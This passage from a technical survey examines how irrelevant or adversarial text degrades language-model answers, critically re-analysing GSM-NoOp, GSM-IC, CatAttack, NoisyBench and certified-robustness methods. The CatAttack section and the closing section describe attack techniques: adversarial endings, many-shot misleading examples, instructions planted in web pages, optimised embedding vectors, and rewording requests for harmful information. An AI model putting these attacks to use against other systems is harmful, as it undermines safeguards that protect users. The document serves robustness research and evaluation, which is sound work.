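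Running the old test on a new model would take some care, because F1 favours a short span copied from the passage and a language model may answer in a full sentence. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at most 57% F1 on any version of SQuAD without a solved example in the prompt, but reached 81% with one. The example probably helped mainly by showing the expected form of the answer. Jia and Liang released their data in 2017, so a current model may also have memorised the questions and distractors from its training text.

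## Irrelevant sentences in questions put to large language models

AddSent misled reading-comprehension systems by adding a sentence that resembled the question. Studies of large language models more often add an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem. Numerical answers are easy to mark, but it can be hard to tell whether the added sentence is irrelevant.

### What makes a sentence irrelevant

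A sentence is irrelevant to a question if the correct answer is the same whether the sentence is true or false. The table sorts the additions in these studies by how useful they seem for answering the question.

| Addition | Example | Why a solver might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated trivia | "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | No apparent reason |
| Text on the same topic | In a problem about Maria's soap, her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months | The purchases are alike |
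| A number about the things counted | Five of the kiwis were smaller than average | Small ones might not count |
| A hint | "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | The person asking may know the answer |

The cats and the shampoo clearly fit the definition. So do the kiwis on a literal reading, since small kiwis are still kiwis.

Adding the hint is a valid edit because it leaves the mathematics unchanged, but the hint is not irrelevant. A student who calculates a length of 61 and then hears the teacher ask whether it could be around 175 has a reason to check the calculation. For anyone who is less than certain, the hint is evidence about the answer, though here it is misleading. A model that changes its answer to match the hint gives the questioner's suggestion more weight than its own working, which is a different error from confusing a neighbour's shampoo with Maria's soap.

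Some irrelevant sentences improve the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B completed the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt also included a statement that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top continuations became words such as "Spanish". The statement about Russia makes it clear that the phrase calls for the name of a language, though it gives no information about Argentina.

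### Five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, introduced a test called GSM-NoOp, which adds details to school arithmetic problems that seem relevant but should not change the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis someone has and mentions that five were smaller than average. Models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop for any model was about 65%. According to *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, a critique of the work, all but one of the open models were small, with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

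Mirzadeh and colleagues took these failures as a reason to doubt that the models reason at all. The inference needs three premises:

1. The size of the kiwis has no bearing on how many there are.
2. A solver that understood the problem would therefore count all of them.
3. Models often leave out the small ones.
4. So the models do not understand the problem, and instead imitate the steps of similar problems from their training.

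A detail about the size of some kiwis doesn't change how many there are, but a similar detail might. If someone picks 100 kiwis and five are small, there are still 100 kiwis. If five are rotten, some readers would answer 95. If the picker throws those five away, 95 is correct.

The second premise is more doubtful. People seldom mention details that don't matter, and school problems rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't need. A solver who knows this could understand that small kiwis are kiwis and still guess that whoever wrote the problem wanted them left out.

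*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) tested this objection. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distractor for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each distractor as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and found only 117 irrelevant. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy dropped by amounts close to those in the original study. On the 117 questions with irrelevant distractors, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

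This is good evidence that much of the original drop came from details that a reasonable solver might use. It is weaker evidence that the models have no trouble with irrelevant details. With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly 4 points either way. The filter also removed some distractors that a careful reader would ignore. One rejected example mentions that the same bags held 8 kilograms last season, which has no bearing on what they hold now. The filter was right to reject another, in which officials later ruled that three of a player's three-point baskets were worth only two, because that changes the answer. If GPT-5.5 and the tested models both tend to treat last season's figures as current, the filter would remove exactly the problems that the models get wrong. A second filter, using Claude Opus, kept 36% of the distractors and also found no clear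 drop, but Claude Opus is also a language model, and the two filters often disagreed. The natural next step is to have people do the filtering.

Knowing how often people get the altered problems wrong would also help to settle the second premise, but none of the benchmarks in this section reports this. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even some adults. So a wrong answer does not prove that the solver lacks understanding, although an error rate far above the human one would be evidence against a model's understanding. No tests of this kind appear to have been published for models released in the second half of 2026.

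### One added sentence and the models of 2022

An earlier test by Shi and colleagues, GSM-IC, uses much less ambiguous additions. They took 100 problems from GSM8K that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added a single sentence just before the question. The sentences came from templates that varied in three ways: whether the sentence shared the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the answer. This gave 58,052 altered problems, of which they used 4,000.

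In the soap problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar that lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. When the problem included the sentence about her neighbour's shampoo, one prompting method led the model to assume that Maria bought soap every 10 months, and it answered $960. With another method, the model answered $96. The number 10 played no part in that calculation, so a distractor can cause an error without supplying the wrong number.

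The table shows the accuracy of code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, with three prompting methods, in which the model wrote out intermediate steps, first split the problem into smaller questions, or wrote a Python program that a computer then ran. The last three columns show its accuracy on altered problems when a remedy was used.

| Method | Clean | Altered | Told to ignore | Example with a distractor | Vote of 20 answers |
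|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Smaller questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 93.4% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 74.6% |

The drops in accuracy from clean to altered problems are probably somewhat larger than the irrelevant sentences alone would cause. Shi and colleagues chose problems that a method had already solved, and some of those successes must have depended on the exact wording. On an unselected set of GSM8K problems, the model got only 60.3% right with intermediate steps. Any change to the wording would undo some of the lucky successes, even if the added sentence did no harm of its own.

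Comparing different added sentences avoids this bias, because all the problems are altered. With intermediate steps, accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Mentioning someone connected with a person in the problem lowered accuracy by 8 points, and including a number similar in size to those in the problem lowered it by 4.

Prompts in the "Told to ignore" column included the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions", which raised accuracy on altered problems by 2 to 5 points and made little difference on ordinary ones. Showing the model a solved example that contained a distractor helped about as much with two of the methods, and more with programs. Taking the most common of 20 answers helped far more and also raised accuracy on ordinary problems, to between 91% and 99%, but it uses 20 times as much computation.

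A stricter score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right with every irrelevant sentence tried on it, about 40 on average. By that measure, the model solved 6% of the problems using intermediate steps and 45% using the best combination of method and voting. The scores would have been higher if Shi and colleagues had tried fewer sentences on each problem.

### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model on any mathematics problem. Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers had the same aim, but those were strings of odd words found with gradients. The new method, CatAttack, produces ordinary English and needs only the model's answers. It has four stages:

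1. **Search.** GPT-4o adds words before or after a problem, criticises its own change and revises it. DeepSeek V3 answers the altered problem, and another model judges the answer. This repeats up to 20 times. V3 stands in for the real target, DeepSeek R1, because R1 writes long reasoning before each answer and is slow and expensive to query. V3 could solve 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the search misled it on 574 of them, or 35%.
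2. **Transfer.** Rajeev and colleagues gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 wrong, about 20%.
3. **Human check.** People found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the one that people worked out. If both shares refer to the 114 problems, about 55 genuine failures remain, or 3.4% of the 1,618.
4. **Selection.** From the successful changes, Rajeev and colleagues picked three endings that fit any problem: the fact about cats, the hint about 175, and the advice "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."

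One of the paper's examples does not show a failure. In the problem, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. With the hint, the model's answer for Bob's weight changed from 171.43 to 160. But 160 is correct, because Jim then weighs 40 and 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of 160. Either the paper lists the two answers in the wrong order, or the model's answer improved.

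Rajeev and colleagues added the three endings to 225 new problems and ran two models six times each. The models were R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate without any ending, the factor by which each ending multiplied it, and the share of problems that failed with at least one ending. The smaller model's error rate without any ending was calculated from its other figures.

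| Model | Clean errors | Saving advice | Cats | Hint | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.5% | 1.7× | 1.0× | 2.0× | 4.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8% | 1.94× | 1.24× | 1.24× | 8.0% |

The best-known result, that the endings triple R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, compares one attempt per problem without the endings to three attempts with them, counting a problem as an error if any of the three fails. If a model errs in 1.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it will err at least once in three attempts on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems without any added text. The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%, slightly more than the 8.0% reported.

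Chance may not explain the whole increase, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. In three attempts at each unaltered problem, it would therefore fail at least once on somewhere between 1.5% and 4.4% of problems. R1's results suggest that its failures overlap in this way. The factors for the separate endings imply error rates of about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%, which add up to about 7%, but only 4.5% of problems failed with at least one ending. A fair baseline would run each unaltered problem three times. Rajeev and colleagues write that they calculated theirs over ten runs per problem, which most naturally means the average error per run. If they instead counted every problem with at least one error in ten runs, chance would explain much less of the increase.

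The factors for single endings avoid this difficulty and suggest that the saving advice and the hint do some harm to R1. The numbers are small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four problems. The sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and little on the smaller model. According to the abstract, that sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the table shows no such increase for either model.

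According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the team presented the work at the COLM conference in 2025. The published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, sets up a larger test of 1,000 GSM8K problems, with six runs for each ending. It prints the accuracy with and without each ending, so the absolute change is visible, but it still defines the attack's overall success as a multiple of the error rate.

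The endings also seemed to make answers longer. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI's o1's was in 9.9%. But responses to an unchanged prompt also vary in length, and Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often a second run of the same prompt would be twice as long as the first.

One geometry problem shows how a hint can change R1's answer. Without the hint, R1 found the correct length, 61, in 2,346 tokens. With it, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, made a mistake in an equation and reached a contradiction. It then reasoned that the problem suggested an answer around 175, and gave 175. The hint may not have caused the mistake, but it supplied an answer when the calculation failed. Unrelated trivia doesn't suggest an answer, which may be why the trivia about cats had so little effect.

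### Distracting documents

Many applications automatically add text to a question, such as documents from a search tool or earlier conversations from a chat program, and some of this text may be irrelevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench to test this situation, using eleven existing tests of document-based answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. To the questions they added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which is a text that a language model wrote to resemble material for that question.

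They report drops of up to 80%, but this figure depends on their use of the harmonic mean. That is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero pulls the whole average down. The 80% drop occurred in a small model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The table gives ordinary averages of the same scores, and by those, the model's score fell 45%.

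| Model | No addition | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

These losses are still large, and even random material caused some of them, but they varied widely. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on a test that requires combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. An added document can't change the answer to a mathematics problem, but it may look like evidence in a test about documents. Lee and colleagues filtered out additions that helped with the task. If some of those that remained stated a wrong answer, the model had to decide which document to trust, and the test measured more than resistance to irrelevant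 text.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors are enough to make a model misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. But in their table, 60.5 is the score with hard negatives, and the score with random documents is 90.0.

### Why similar text does more harm

In both GSM-IC and NoisyBench, additions that resembled the question generally did the most damage. Zhu and colleagues' filler words, which resemble nothing in a problem, did almost no damage. One reason is that similar text offers a plausible wrong answer, such as a price in a problem about prices. Another may be how a model distributes its attention.

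Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, studied the second reason using questions whose answer was in one of many passages. They filled the rest of the input, up to 128,000 tokens, with a mix of easy and hard distractors. The easy ones were either a repeated filler text about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages. The hard ones were Wikipedia passages that a search engine returned for the question, excluding any that contained the answer.

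Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0 to 10%, and then much more slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, that first 10% accounted for 58% of the total loss in accuracy. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a tenth of 128,000 tokens is about a hundred passages.

The explanation starts from how attention works. A model gives every token a score, raises the number e to the power of that score, and divides by the total, so a modest difference in scores becomes a large difference in attention. If p is the share of distractors that are hard, the correct passage receives

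attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

Here a is the pull of the distractors if all of them were easy, b is their pull if all were hard, and c is the pull of everything else, such as the instructions, all relative to the pull of the correct passage. In an invented example with a = 1, b = 30 and c = 0, the correct passage gets 50% of the attention when none of the distractors are hard, 20% when 10% are hard, and 3% when all are hard. Almost two thirds of the total loss comes from making the first 10% of the distractors hard.

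Gao and colleagues studied the attention components of Llama-3.1-8B that are most active in finding relevant passages and measured an average score gap of 5.83 between hard and easy distractors. Since e^5.83 is about 340, a token in a hard distractor receives about 340 times as much attention as one in an easy distractor. When a tenth of the distractors are hard, they receive about 97% of the attention given to all distractors.

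This explanation fits the shape of the accuracy curve, but it failed one test. Sharpening the model's attention should favour the correct passage, which has the highest score, yet it lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues reply that the model had not been trained with sharper attention, which is plausible but leaves open how much attention contributes to the errors. Zhu and colleagues' results with misspellings also suggest caution, because the amount of attention that fragments drew did not predict the loss of accuracy.

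Gao and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps. They removed hard distractors step by step from an input in which 80% of the distractors were hard, then removed random passages from an input that was mostly random passages. As the input shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose about equally in both cases, so the gain came from the shorter input. Removing hard distractors helped clearly more only near the end, when almost none remained. An application would therefore do better to avoid retrieving misleading passages than to remove some of them later.

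### Rewarding a model for finding the right text

The prompt remedies from GSM-IC don't obviously carry over to long documents. Lee and colleagues tried a prompting method designed for large collections of text, and it rarely helped. They then trained three models on questions with distractors, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model produces itself. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. The other added a "rationale-aware reward" for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of the reasoning, which a second model compared with a reference.

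The table gives harmonic means over the eleven tests with hard negatives.

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Supervised | Reward for answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The additional reward raised scores by about two points in each model. Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.7. Scores on noisy text alone also can't show whether training made the models better at ignoring distractors or simply better at the tasks.

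Supervised training did badly in two of the three models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing earlier abilities. But Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated arithmetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that training on strong distractors improved performance on problems both like and unlike those in training.

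### Longer reasoning and explicit graphs

A model with a reasoning mode can use extra tokens to work out whether a sentence matters. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, measured how many extra tokens this takes on arithmetic problems in Bangla, to which they added three kinds of distractor. In an invented example, a boy has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, and the distractors could be his sister's 7 mangoes, the weight of each mango, or an abandoned plan to buy 5 more. After GPT-4.1 and one native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same, 3,685 altered problems remained.

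The table gives results on the larger of the paper's two collections. In the last row, the model has learned to write its solution as a graph, a method called DAGGER.

| Model | Clean | With distractors | Tokens, clean | Tokens, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 336 | 710 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |
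| Gemma 3 12B with DAGGER | 78.8% | 66.8% | 237 | 356 |

The reasoning model lost 14 points, fewer than the ordinary models, but its answers became almost twice as long. The comparison does not show whether reasoning caused the smaller loss, because the models come from different families and nobody ran Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off. Quantities that belonged to other people or places, like the sister's mangoes, caused the most errors.

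Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern. As distractors more closely resembled the question, models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right. They conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse when there are distractors. The pattern does not show this, because a confusing distractor could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer.

With DAGGER, the model writes a graph that lists each quantity in the problem, marks whether it is a distractor, and states which quantities each calculation uses. An ordinary program then works back from the final result and computes only what it depends on. The model was trained on 3,000 examples with graphs and another 3,000 problems with reinforcement learning, none of which had deliberately added distractors. On all the Bangla problems, clean and altered, the trained Gemma model scored 69.4% with 359 tokens per problem, and Qwen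 3 8B scored 71.4% with 3,128.

To test whether the distractor labels matter, Al Nazi and colleagues trained another version that wrote graphs without them. It scored 60.4% on altered problems, compared with 65.4% for the version with labels, while on clean problems the two were less than a point apart. Deciding explicitly whether each number matters therefore seems to help, but the model can still mislabel a number, and the program will then calculate a wrong answer without raising an error.

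## Training, redesign and guarantees

A system's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it answers correctly on the original text and on every text that a stated set of edits can produce. An attack gives an upper limit on this share, since it may miss an edit that causes a wrong answer. Testing every edited text would give the exact figure, but there are usually too many to check. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, count 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" when each word may contain one typo. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit. It is the share of inputs that the system gets right and for which a proof shows that no edit in the set makes the answer wrong.

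### Training on noisy text

The simplest defence is to train a system on text that contains errors, but this gives no proof that the system will withstand them. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tried it on translation into English, using a network that builds each word's vector from its characters. They trained the network on some kinds of error and tested it on others. The errors included scrambling, which puts all the letters of a word in random order, and human errors from collections such as Wikipedia's edit history and essays by language learners. The table gives results for German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

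| Errors in training | Clean test | Swaps | Scrambled | Keyboard | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Human | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of error almost eliminated the loss from that kind and did little for the others. Training on scrambling did help with swaps, but scrambling can itself produce a swap. Training on both artificial kinds raised the score on human errors by less than two points. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the human errors and found that a third reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third were omitted letters, neither of which their artificial errors included.

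The score of 34.6 after training on human errors is less impressive than it looks, because the errors used in training and testing came from the same list. The German list covered only 1,344 words, so the network could memorise the misspellings one by one. The program that inserted the errors replaced every word on the list, so the network rarely saw those words spelled correctly. That would explain why it did worse on clean text than on text with errors.

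Training on a broader mix of artificial errors worked better. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), it recovered 20% of the BLEU score lost to human errors in Czech and 50% in German. Inserted letters, which Belinkov and Bisk had not tried, were the second most useful type of error in the mix. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a test set of Reddit comments.

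People who use a large language model often can't retrain it, but they may be able to restrict its output. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalised every token that was not a permitted answer. Irregular spacing had lowered Gemma 3 1B's score on five-option questions from 43% to 0%. Combining the penalty with a prompt that listed the permitted answers raised the score back above 40%. Guessing would score 20%, so a score of 0% means that the model's outputs no longer had the expected form. The penalty and prompt restored that form, but the experiment reveals little about whether the model had misread any words.

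### Training against an attack

Adversarial training uses chosen errors instead of random ones. At each step, a program searches for an edit that misleads the current model and adds the edited text to the training data. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested this method on a small convolutional network that reads film-review sentences character by character. They let the attacker make up to three keyboard errors. Because they allowed only one replacement for each character, they could check every combination, up to 1,436,026 for a sentence.

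| Training | Clean | Under *HotFlip* | Every edit checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random errors | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network seems almost immune to *HotFlip*, the gradient attack that supplied its training examples. Yet for two thirds of the reviews it had classified correctly, some combination of three typos still made it misclassify them. In these experiments, *HotFlip* missed edits such as changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times". A network can therefore score high against one attack and still have very low robust accuracy. The network in the last row avoids this because it was trained with a limit on the effect of all the edits at once.

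### Adding up the worst cases

Interval bound propagation computes this limit. The method is easiest to follow in a classifier that gives each word a score, adds the scores and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The table shows such a classifier, with invented scores, applied to the review "slow but warm and funny". The third column gives the lowest score of any allowed variant of the word.

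| Word | Score | Lowest score of a variant | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| but | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| warm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| funny | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

An attacker chooses a variant for each word independently, so the lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest scores:

lowest total = Σ min s(v), with v ranging over the variants of each word.

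Here the total is 0.3, which is above zero, so no combination of variants can make the label negative. If each word has 50 variants, the proof covers 50⁵ (about 312 million) texts but requires only 250 score lookups. If the lowest score for "funny" were 0.7 instead of 1.2, the total would be −0.2 and the proof would fail. For this classifier, a successful attack would then also exist, because the attacker could choose the lowest-scoring variant of each word.

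Certifying a neural network takes more steps, because the network represents each word by a vector instead of one score. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, find the lowest and highest value that each number in the vector can take across all the variants. These ranges form a box that contains every variant. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum in the next layer, the method multiplies positive weights by the tops of the ranges and negative weights by the bottoms. It does the reverse to find the lowest, and repeats both calculations for each layer. The correct label is certified if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label.

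These limits are safe but can be much too wide. Suppose two units in a network always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attack exists.

Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the network to keep the ranges narrow. The training minimises

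(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss,

where κ rises gradually from zero and the ranges start small and widen. They let an attacker replace any number of words in an IMDB review with similar ones, which gives a median of 10³¹ versions of a review. A convolutional network trained in this way had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, and it scored 75.0% against a search for harmful replacements. Its robust accuracy must lie between those two figures. For a network trained on random replacements, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 35.2%, so its robust accuracy is almost unknown. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

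### Limiting the number of edits

The assumption that an attacker can change every word is often too strong. If the attacker can change only two words of the sample review, the total falls by at most the two largest drops, 0.5 and 0.4, which leaves 0.8. Networks have no such simple list of drops, so Huang and colleagues take all the texts with one edit and multiply their distance from the original by the number of edits allowed. For two edits in the sample classifier, this means counting the largest drop twice, which gives 1.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.7. With four edits it gives −0.3, and the proof fails, although the earlier calculation showed that even five edits are harmless.

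Huang and colleagues cover replaced letters but not inserted or deleted ones. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers all three. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The paper's method limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's scores. If one edit can reduce the correct label's lead by at most 1, for example, then a lead above 2 survives any two edits. On news topics, the paper's convolutional classifier had a certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Huang and colleagues' network got 87.1% of news items right under every combination of two keyboard errors, partly because they allowed only one alternative for each character, which left fewer combinations to cover. Interpreting a certified accuracy therefore requires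 knowing exactly which edits it covers.

### One code for a word and its misspellings

Interval bounds require a network designed and trained to work with them. Jones and colleagues instead place a fixed encoder in front of an ordinary classifier. The encoder replaces each word and its misspellings with the same code, so most of the differences between them never reach the classifier.

The difficulty is that a typo may belong to two words. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If the two words have different codes, "aut" can match only one of them, and an attacker can use it to change the code of the other. Giving all words the same code would stop every attack and make the text useless. Jones and colleagues call these two aims stability, which favours few codes per word, and fidelity, which favours keeping words apart. They group the 100,000 most frequent words so as to maximise

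γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability,

with γ = 0.3. Both terms give more weight to common words. Merging "at" with the rare word "abet" therefore costs little, while merging "at" with "about" costs a lot. A typo that could come from several words receives the code of the most common one.

The attacker may make one edit in every word, but not to its first or last letter. This allows about 10⁹⁷ versions of an average review in SST-2. After encoding, 66% of the reviews have only one version left, and most of the others have fewer than nine. Jones and colleagues can then run BERT on every remaining version to get the exact robust accuracy, which averaged 71.3% over six tasks. With Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser in front of BERT, accuracy was 35.3% against a limited attack, so the robust accuracy of that system may be lower.

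These defenses lower accuracy on clean text, as the table shows for sentiment. The values in the last column come from a proof in the first row and from exact checks in the second and third.

| | Classifier | Edits covered | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, with defence | Right under every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Convolutional, IMDB | Similar words, any number | 89% | 81% | 74.2% |
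| Huang and colleagues | Convolutional, Stanford treebank | Three keyboard errors | 79.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Jones and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 | One typo in every word | 93.8% | 83.1% | 80.7% |

All three defences lower accuracy on clean text by 5 to 11 points. Jones and colleagues' encoder does best under attack partly because BERT is a better classifier to begin with. Its accuracy is 80.7%, against a guaranteed 73.1% for Huang and colleagues. The 74.9% that Jones and colleagues use for this comparison is the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained network under *HotFlip*. Clean accuracy falls further on tasks that depend on more of the words. When BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder lowered its clean accuracy from 84.6% to 69.1%.

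### Why the proofs stop short of large language models

Interval bounds widen with every layer. If each layer only doubled their width, 12 layers would widen them by a factor of about 4,000 and 32 layers by a factor of about 4 billion. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT from this method because the bounds widen too much. Jones and colleagues also point out that two spellings of a word may have different numbers of tokens, so there is no position-by-position range to start from.

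Work from 2026 has not removed these obstacles. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) concludes that exact solvers and interval-type methods still apply only to small networks, though recent progress may eventually make it possible to verify single properties of very large models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still uses a convolutional classifier as its example of certified robustness for text. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), the guarantees that exist for large language models instead cover software wrapped around the model, average behaviour over a distribution of prompts, or logs of what the model did. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) offers exact proofs for the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, but these proofs cover only a filter's final classification layer.

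Random sampling comes closest to a guarantee for the model's own answers, because it needs no access to the network. The system answers many randomly altered versions of the input and returns the most common answer. Suppose an input has ten words and each version keeps three of them and hides the other seven. If an attacker changes one word, 70% of the versions hide it, so at most 30% of the votes can change. An answer that had 90% of the votes before the attack keeps at least 60% and still wins. If the attacker changes two words, only 47% of the versions hide both, so no majority is large enough to guarantee that the answer stays the same.

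*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to GPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered versions of each input. With 95% confidence, the answers stayed the same despite changes to an average of 1.58 words in SST-2 reviews, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in GSM8K problems.

These figures may not be full guarantees, for two reasons. First, they apply to an input that a language model has already shortened by removing the less informative words, and an attacker's edit could change which words it removes. Second, the proof assumes that two texts with the same kept words become identical once the other words are replaced, but CluCERT replaces words with their own synonyms, so the replacement can still depend on the attacker's word.

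### More computation for each answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a defence that needs neither retraining nor a list of possible edits. They let two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. The tasks were addition, multiplication and harder mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and the attacker could write almost anything in it. The attack succeeded only if the model gave a particular wrong answer, which was 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

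One attack used a passage of many solved examples that all showed the wrong pattern. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation. When the attack aimed to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because the model needs some computation to work out that wrong answer. Instructions planted in a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

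Other attacks still worked when the model used more computation. With access to the model's internal values, Zaremba and colleagues could insert optimised vectors in place of ordinary tokens. More computation made these attacks less effective on nearly every task, but attacks with enough vectors still worked at every level of computation tested. A program that reworded requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts, however much computation the model used, which Zaremba and colleagues attribute to unclear rules about what counts as harmful. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini more vulnerable by getting it to reason less.

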